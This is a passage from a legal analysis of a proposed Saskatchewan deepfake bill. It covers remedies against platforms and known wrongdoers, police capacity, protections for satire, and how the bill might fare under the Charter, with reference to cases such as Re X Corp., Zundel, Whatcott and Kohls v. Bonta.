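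TR's dispute with X is a harder test of how far a provincial law can reach. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is an online body that decides small civil disputes and intimate-image claims. In March 2025 its vice-chair, Eric Regehr, ordered X to remove and delete the intimate image in dispute (file IS-1-2025-000905). X geoblocked the image, which hid it from users in Canada but left it visible elsewhere.

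On 4 September 2025, in *Re X Corp.*, 2025 BCCRT 1228 (file IS-2-2025-003711), Regehr imposed the maximum penalty of $100,000 on X. He called geoblocking "really not a solution at all" for someone who knows that most of the world can still see the image. Canadians could also get around the block with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. X had offered only brief arguments and hadn't explained why it couldn't delete the image. The penalty was payable to the provincial government, and TR got nothing for the time she had spent.

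Regehr didn't rely on *Equustek*. The judge in that case had used a court's general power to do justice between the parties, whereas Regehr's power came from a provincial statute. The tribunal has no authority to decide constitutional questions, including whether a province can legislate about images beyond its borders, so he presumed that the law was valid. X asked a court to review the order, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was "deeply disturbed" (The Canadian Press, *B.C. Attorney General ‘deeply disturbed’ by social media giant’s intimate image case*, 2025).

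TR then applied for a second $100,000 penalty because the image was still up outside Canada. Regehr refused on 2 November 2026. X had sent much fuller evidence this time, including a legal expert's opinion that the image would be lawful in the United States. Regehr found that X still hadn't met the strict terms of the order but had made "every reasonable effort" by geoblocking. He relied on comity, the principle that one country's courts should respect the authority of others. He also refused to make TR pay X's legal fees, partly because that could discourage other victims.

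News reports disagree about what happened to the first penalty. The Canadian Press (2026), in *B.C. tribunal rules X can’t be fined*, reports that Regehr reversed it. Steacy reports only that a further penalty was refused, and adds that no court decision on the first one has appeared. Her account is more detailed and fits the 2025 decision, which warned X that TR could seek another penalty if it kept disobeying. So the first penalty is probably still before the court.

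The ruling doesn't bind judges in Saskatchewan. A judge of the Court of King's Bench has the same general powers as the judge in *Equustek* and could use them to make a worldwide order. But if the judge relied on the province's Privacy Act or Defamation Act, X could argue, as it did in British Columbia, that a provincial statute doesn't apply outside the province. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They’re Both Wrong* distinguishes whether Canada can demand global removal from whether X should take down such images anyway. That distinction is sound, but it doesn't help a victim when the platform won't remove the images voluntarily.

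Geoblocking would help more with some fakes than others. It would do nearly everything needed to deal with the Moe advertisements, because those scams are aimed at Canadians. (X can't block by province, so a Saskatchewan order carried out this way would cover the whole country.) It would help the student shown in the fake nude less, though most people who know her would no longer come across the image.

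A takedown order doesn't stop people from posting new copies. One account kept posting TR's image, and X blocked further posts on six dates between late April and early June 2025, each time after she reported them. X acted promptly, but she had to keep searching for the image. Twenty months after the first order, accounts on X were still posting it.

### When the victim knows who did it

The student, by contrast, knows her classmate's name. People who received the picture can testify about who sent it. Once she sues, he has to hand over relevant documents, which could include his messages and the files on his phone. He lives in Saskatchewan, so she doesn't have to argue about jurisdiction. If he ignored an order to delete the picture, he would risk punishment for contempt, which a scammer abroad has little reason to worry about.

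Recent awards in British Columbia show how much a known defendant may have to pay. In December 2026 the tribunal ordered a man to pay $75,000 for sharing a woman's intimate images and then demanding money to remove them, according to The Canadian Press' *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (2026). That is the most the tribunal can award, and until March 2026 the limit was $5,000.

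*Sharing Someone's Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000* (Lee, 2026) describes a Kamloops man who had to pay a former partner $50,000. He said he had sent the intimate pictures only in private messages, but the tribunal still held him responsible after at least twelve of them circulated online. One post was viewed more than 30,000 times. In July, *Man ordered to pay $20K in damages for sharing woman's intimate images* (Steacy, 2026) reported an award against a man who had repeatedly posted videos he took of a "near stranger".

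These cases seem to have involved real images, not AI fakes. They also came from a tribunal with a simple online process, which Saskatchewan doesn't have. The student would have to go to court, where a lawyer could cost more than she recovers from a classmate with a part-time job. But a lawyer's letter costs far less than a lawsuit, and setting out what he could owe might persuade him to delete the picture and pay something without a trial.

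Her case would be harder if the picture came from an anonymous account, but not nearly as hard as the grandmother's. A student who sets up a fake account on his own phone, using his parents' internet connection, probably hasn't hidden his identity as carefully as a professional fraudster would. One or two disclosure orders might be enough to identify him.

He could also say that he only passed on a picture someone else had made. That might defeat a claim under the new bill, but not one under the Privacy Act.

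### What police can do

A police investigation costs the victim nothing, and officers have powers she lacks, including searching homes, seizing phones and asking other countries' police for help. Police usually need a judge's approval to learn who is behind an internet account. The Supreme Court of Canada established this in 2014 in a case from Saskatoon, where officers had asked an internet provider for a customer's name without a warrant.

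Police can break up a grandparent scam when enough agencies work on it. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over calls from the Montreal area. The callers had posed as grandchildren who needed bail money and taken more than $21 million from older people in the United States. A Saskatchewan victim's caller might also be in Canada. But the Montreal investigation concerned hundreds of victims, and a similar effort over one loss of $5,000 seems unlikely.

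Saskatchewan's police already deal with a lot of fraud. The Saskatchewan RCMP (2025) said reports of frauds over $5,000 rose 192 per cent between 2014 and 2024, and the Regina Police Service (2025) said it was receiving reports of online and telephone scams almost daily. McLeod expects the police to enforce his law, but no force appears to have said publicly whether it has enough investigators to do so. No report of the bill mentions extra money for the police. A new offence might be easier to prove, but officers would still have to find the offender.

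The Moe advertisements are the clearest test so far of whether the province can reach the people who make the fakes. *Saskatchewan's Moe trying to track down creators of AI 'deepfakes'* (Global News, 2025) reports that the premier said in August 2025 that his government was doing whatever it could to find those responsible, though he admitted such scams were difficult to prevent. When reporters asked McLeod in November 2026 whether the province was working to identify them, he said he couldn't discuss any details, according to Simes. Ministers often refuse to discuss investigations, so his answer doesn't show whether this one has stalled or even exists. But fifteen months after Moe's promise, the government doesn't appear to have named anyone. The retired customer who lost $20,000 would have far fewer resources than the government to find the same kind of person.

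## Does the bill leave enough room for satire and political speech?

Simes quotes McLeod assuring reporters that people could safely keep using AI for content "meant in good fun", provided it didn't amount to defamation or deception.

Defamation law already limits satire, but Canadian courts have given political humour a good deal of room. In 1980, British Columbia's Court of Appeal overturned a damages award to a provincial minister, Bill Vander Zalm, over a newspaper cartoon that showed him happily pulling the wings off flies. The judges treated the cartoon as fair comment on how he did his job.

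The limit on deception is harder to apply. No reader thought that Vander Zalm tortured flies, because anyone can see that a cartoon is a drawing. But a deepfake looks like a recording, and good parody is often deadpan. If 100,000 people watch a clip and one in 200 misses the joke, the clip has fooled 500 people. A law against deception therefore has to define which viewers must be fooled for a clip to count as deceptive.

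A similar question came up when Parliament was debating the federal offence on fake nudes. Rosel Kim, a lawyer at the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, asked whether the survivor or the police would decide if an image is "likely to be mistaken" for a recording, paNOW reported. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would think. That test helps with an absurd clip, but a reasonable person may judge the same video differently on a comedian's channel than in a family chat.

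The maker's purpose can matter as much as the setting. Nichols mentions a deepfake in which Prime Minister Mark Carney appears to call for a ban on cars, and classifies it as disinformation. A comedian who thought Carney's climate policies were silly could have made the same video as a joke.

### How Alberta and Parliament treat satire

The federal ban on political deepfakes applies only to people who intend to mislead, and it has a defence for parody and satire. The intent requirement already protects most satirists, since they don't want to mislead anyone. The defence matters when a comedian wants viewers to believe a clip for ten seconds before the punchline, because a prosecutor could call that an intent to mislead.

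Alberta's law has no such defence. The first-reading version of the bill makes an exception only for consent, and few politicians would consent to ridicule. Since the maker's intent doesn't matter, a satirist would have to argue that no reasonable person would believe the clip, or that it wasn't likely to mislead electors "if distributed or published by the creator". That wording suggests a judge should consider the clip as its maker would have published it, including any caption.

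Elections Alberta describes the ban more loosely, as covering deepfakes that are "likely or intended to mislead electors", and doesn't distinguish between people who make them and people who share them. A cautious comedian who read only that summary might drop a lawful joke. He would also have reason to worry about the Election Commissioner's power to order him to destroy a video. The order must include details of the alleged breach and a deadline, and he can ask for more time, but the provision doesn't require a hearing first.

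The Government of Alberta justifies the ban by saying that deepfakes make it harder for people to tell whether online content is authentic, which could undermine democracy. Its news release on the bill, *Boosting transparency and election integrity*, also presents the ban as a protection for voters. No campaign by satirists against the law has surfaced, and neither has a government explanation for leaving out a satire defence. The government could argue that a defence would let a hostile campaign pass off any fake as a joke. That is a real risk, but judges can deal with it by looking at what the maker did, as they do whenever a defendant says he was joking.

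Saskatchewan's bill seems to fall between the two. As Simes describes it, the bill allows parody and satire, which Alberta's text doesn't mention, but only if they aren't "manipulative".

### A joke about the premier

Suppose a comedian in Regina makes an AI video in which Moe stands at a lectern and announces that every household will keep one of the Bell data centre's servers in its basement and get free heating in return. The caption reads "Satire, made with AI". A man who dislikes Moe crops out the caption and posts the video with the words "He actually said this". His aunt believes him and sends the video to her curling club, and one member pays an electrician $600 to prepare her basement for a server.

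If Moe were a federal party leader, the case would be fairly simple under the federal ban. The comedian meant to amuse people and would have the satire defence. The man who cropped the video meant to mislead them, and his own words help prove it. His aunt believed what she shared, so she would not have broken the ban.

If Moe were Alberta's premier, the result would probably be the same. The aunt had no intent to mislead, but the nephew did. The comedian would have to rely on his caption to show that his version was unlikely to mislead electors. Without the caption, he would struggle to show this if the imitation was good enough, however funny the script.

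Under the Saskatchewan bill as reported, the comedian could be in the worst position of the three, because he created the video and the reports name only creators as defendants. If the test is whether content actually deceived someone, the club member could claim her $600 from him and ask a judge to make him destroy the original, captioned version. The nephew, who caused the deception, could argue that he created nothing. A judge would look for a way to avoid that result, perhaps by treating the cropped clip as new content, but the comedian would still have to hire a lawyer.

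Moe could also sue, but he would struggle to show that the video was defamatory. Appearing to announce an eccentric heating policy would make him look foolish rather than dishonest, and voters are used to hearing politicians' ideas called foolish.

### How a court would test the law

The comedian could argue in his defence that the Act breaches the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a part of the constitution that courts can use to strike down laws. The Charter restricts only governments, but it still applies to a statute that one private person uses to sue another. An advocacy group might also challenge the Act without waiting for a case like his.

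The comedian would begin with section 2(b), which guarantees "freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression" (quoted in Meredith-Flister, 2020, *Are some political ideas simply too dangerous to express?*). This step is usually easy because the Supreme Court of Canada treats almost any attempt to convey meaning, except violence, as expression. Hate speech and deliberately false news qualify, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *New Podcast Episodes*. A deepfake, even a fraudulent one, very probably would too.

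The government would then have to justify the limit under section 1, which allows reasonable limits on rights in a free and democratic society. Judges use a test from *R. v. Oakes*, a 1986 case about a man caught with hashish oil. The government must show four things:

1. The law has a purpose important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. The limit is rationally connected to that purpose.
3. The limit restricts the right no more than is reasonably necessary.
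4. The good the law does outweighs the harm to the right.

Laws that restrict speech fail most often at the third step. The government only has to choose a law within a range of reasonable options, not the least restrictive one possible. But a judge will ask why it passed over an obvious, less restrictive alternative that would have worked about as well.

Saskatchewan could also avoid the test by using section 33 of the Charter, the "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature declare that a law applies despite section 2 for up to five years at a time. The province did this in 2023 for a law on the names and pronouns pupils use at school. Nothing in the coverage suggests that McLeod's bill invokes the clause.

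### Two bans on falsehood that failed

In *R. v. Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court voted four to three to strike down the Criminal Code offence of spreading false news. The offence applied to anyone who wilfully published a statement that they knew was false and that was likely to harm "a public interest". Ernst Zundel had published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

The majority held that section 2(b) protects even deliberate lies, partly because people can tell them for worthwhile ends. Justice Beverley McLachlin gave the example of a campaigner who cites false statistics to persuade people that cruelty to animals must stop. The majority then found that the offence could not be justified under section 1. The offence came from a 1275 English statute against false tales about the great men of the realm, and the majority would not let the government supply a modern purpose, such as racial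 tolerance, that Parliament had never had in mind. McLachlin also found that "a public interest" could mean almost anything, so the offence could deter people with unpopular views from speaking. The three dissenting judges thought the offence served a legitimate aim and was narrow enough, since it applied only to people who knew they were lying.

The other case involved an election law. Section 91(1) of the Canada Elections Act banned certain false statements about candidates and other political figures if they were made with the intention of affecting an election. The banned statements included false claims that someone had committed a crime, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Government Prohibit the Spread of Falsehoods in an Election?* explains. Violators could face up to five years in prison. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a charity and advocacy group, challenged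 the ban.

The rule had applied only to people who "knowingly" made such statements until Parliament removed that word in 2018. The government argued in court that the rule still required a person to know the statement was false. Justice Breese Davies of the Ontario Superior Court disagreed in February 2021, because Parliament had deliberately taken the word out. Without it, a voter could commit an offence by repeating a false story he believed. She found that the government had not justified going that far and struck the rule down. Parliament restored the knowledge requirement within months.

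Her ruling doesn't bind judges in Saskatchewan, though they would take it seriously. It also shows McLeod's drafters that a court might not fix their bill by adding a word they left out.

Requiring knowledge is not always enough, since the offence in *Zundel* required it and was still struck down. The harm must also be specific. Defamatory libel, which survived a Charter challenge, requires knowledge and concerns a particular person's reputation. A Saskatchewan ban on knowingly using a deepfake to take someone's money would also meet both conditions. A ban on content that "undermines trust", one of the harms the government named when it introduced the bill, would look much more like the law in *Zundel*.

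McLeod has sometimes described his aims very broadly. Speaking about the Defamation Act in 2025, he said he wanted to protect Saskatchewan citizens "from false information" as well as from defamatory comments, according to paNOW. A law is much easier to defend in court if its purpose is to prevent fraud rather than falsehood.

### Liability for deception

Much of the bill should survive a Charter challenge. Courts give more protection to speech that helps people find the truth, take part in politics or express who they are, and they accept limits more readily on other speech. The promoter who uses the hardware-store owner's face to steal a customer's savings is hardly contributing to public debate, and neither is the student's classmate who circulates a fake nude. A consent-based rule on intimate images would restrict little political speech, although someone might test it with a crude sexual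 caricature of a politician.

The government can also argue that a right to sue, which can't lead to prison or a criminal record, restricts speech less than a ban enforced by the police. Saskatchewan has a useful precedent in *Whatcott*, a 2013 case about anti-gay flyers. The Supreme Court upheld most of the hate speech provision in the province's human rights code, even though the provision didn't require proof that the publisher intended to spread hatred. The Court accepted that a law meant to prevent and remedy discrimination could focus on effects. Defamation law doesn't normally require intent either.

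But *Whatcott* is also relevant to satire. The same provision banned material that "ridicules" or "belittles" people, and the Court struck out those words because such speech, though offensive, doesn't necessarily expose anyone to hatred. The Court allowed the province to limit speech with serious effects but required it to leave room for mockery.

Comedians can't count on winning civil cases easily. In 2021, the Supreme Court overturned a $35,000 award against the Quebec comedian Mike Ward for jokes about a young singer with a disability, but only after years of litigation and by five votes to four. The case was a discrimination claim under Quebec law, not a challenge to a statute.

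A company or politician might sue a satirist mainly to make him take a video down, and the cost of defending the lawsuit could make him comply even if he would have won. Ontario and British Columbia let judges dismiss lawsuits over speech on matters of public interest at an early stage, unless the plaintiff can show that the claim has merit and the harm is serious enough to justify continuing the case. No report of Saskatchewan's bill mentions a similar safeguard.

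Orders to remove or destroy content restrict speech more than damages do. Such an order is easy to justify once a judge has found a video fraudulent at trial, but one made before trial could keep a political joke offline for an entire election campaign, even if the comedian later won. Under the existing tests, a judge who thought the clip might be satire would normally refuse a pre-trial order, so the danger would be greatest if the bill relaxed those tests for every kind of content.

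### Labels as compelled speech

The duty to mark AI content raises a separate Charter problem, because freedom of expression includes the freedom not to say something. Canadian courts worked out the main principles in tobacco cases. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made tobacco companies print health warnings without attributing them to the government, because the government hadn't shown why the warnings had to be unattributed. In 2007, the Court upheld a new law that required warnings to cover half of the package but let companies attribute them to the federal health department.

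An "AI-generated" label is short and true, and it doesn't require anyone to endorse an opinion. A court would probably accept it on the promoter's investment video and the store owner's advertisement for her sale. Commercial speech has less protection than political speech, and customers have good reason to want to know whether a real person is recommending a product.

A compulsory label on satire is harder to defend. The comedian in Regina was happy to add a caption, but another might want viewers to work out the joke for themselves. If the label must stay on screen throughout, it could ruin a sketch that depends on a slow reveal. The European Union lets satirists disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work, so the province would have to explain why it couldn't do the same.

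It would also have to show that the label does enough good. The second step of the *Oakes* test would be fairly easy to meet, since a judge can accept as common sense that labels help some viewers. The fourth step, which weighs the benefits against the burden, could be harder. Fraudsters will mostly ignore the duty, and labels don't reliably stop people from being influenced by what they see. If the burden falls mainly on honest people, including those whose videos are true, the benefits may look small by comparison.

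### What happened in California

American courts have already considered a case much like the captionless joke. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to call her a "diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without the label. That September, California passed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued to block them.

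One law, AB 2839, banned knowingly or recklessly distributing false and materially deceptive content about candidates in the months around an election. Anyone who received the content could sue. Satire was lawful if it carried a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez suspended nearly all of AB 2839. He found that a disclaimer of the required size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. He left in place the requirement for a spoken notice in audio-only recordings, which he considered less of a burden. In August 2025, he struck the law down for violating the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. He also blocked AB 2655, which made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, because a federal statute protects platforms from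 liability for what users post. It is unclear whether an appeal court has since reviewed either decision.

*Kohls v. Bonta* would carry limited weight in Saskatchewan. The First Amendment has no equivalent of section 1, and American judges strike down most laws that restrict political speech based on its content. Canadian judges have upheld limits on hate speech and election spending that would fail in the United States. Even so, the finding about the size of the label would be relevant at the third step of the *Oakes* test, and a province that wants to label satire should make sure the label doesn't obscure the joke.

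### What the bill's text would have to settle

The most important question is whether the bill requires intent to deceive. If it does, the comedian and the aunt would be safe, the nephew would not, and a Charter challenge to the right to sue would probably fail. If people can instead commit an offence by sharing a fake they believe is real, Davies's ruling would be a strong argument for striking that offence down. A defence of reasonable care, which many provincial offences allow, would weaken the argument but not remove it, because people seldom check a video before sharing it.

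A civil claim that doesn't require intent is the hardest case to predict. *Whatcott* and defamation law would help the province, but the effect on political satire would count against it. The result could depend on whether the bill requires real harm to an identifiable person and includes a defence specific to satire. A judge who found the law too broad might remove a few words or add an exception rather than strike down the whole Act.

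The Assembly could use the committee stage to remove much of the doubt by requiring an intent to deceive and adopting the federal defence for parody and satire. Fraudsters would gain little from either change, because a man who used a shopkeeper's face to collect $20,000 would have trouble persuading a judge that it was parody or that he didn't intend to deceive anyone.
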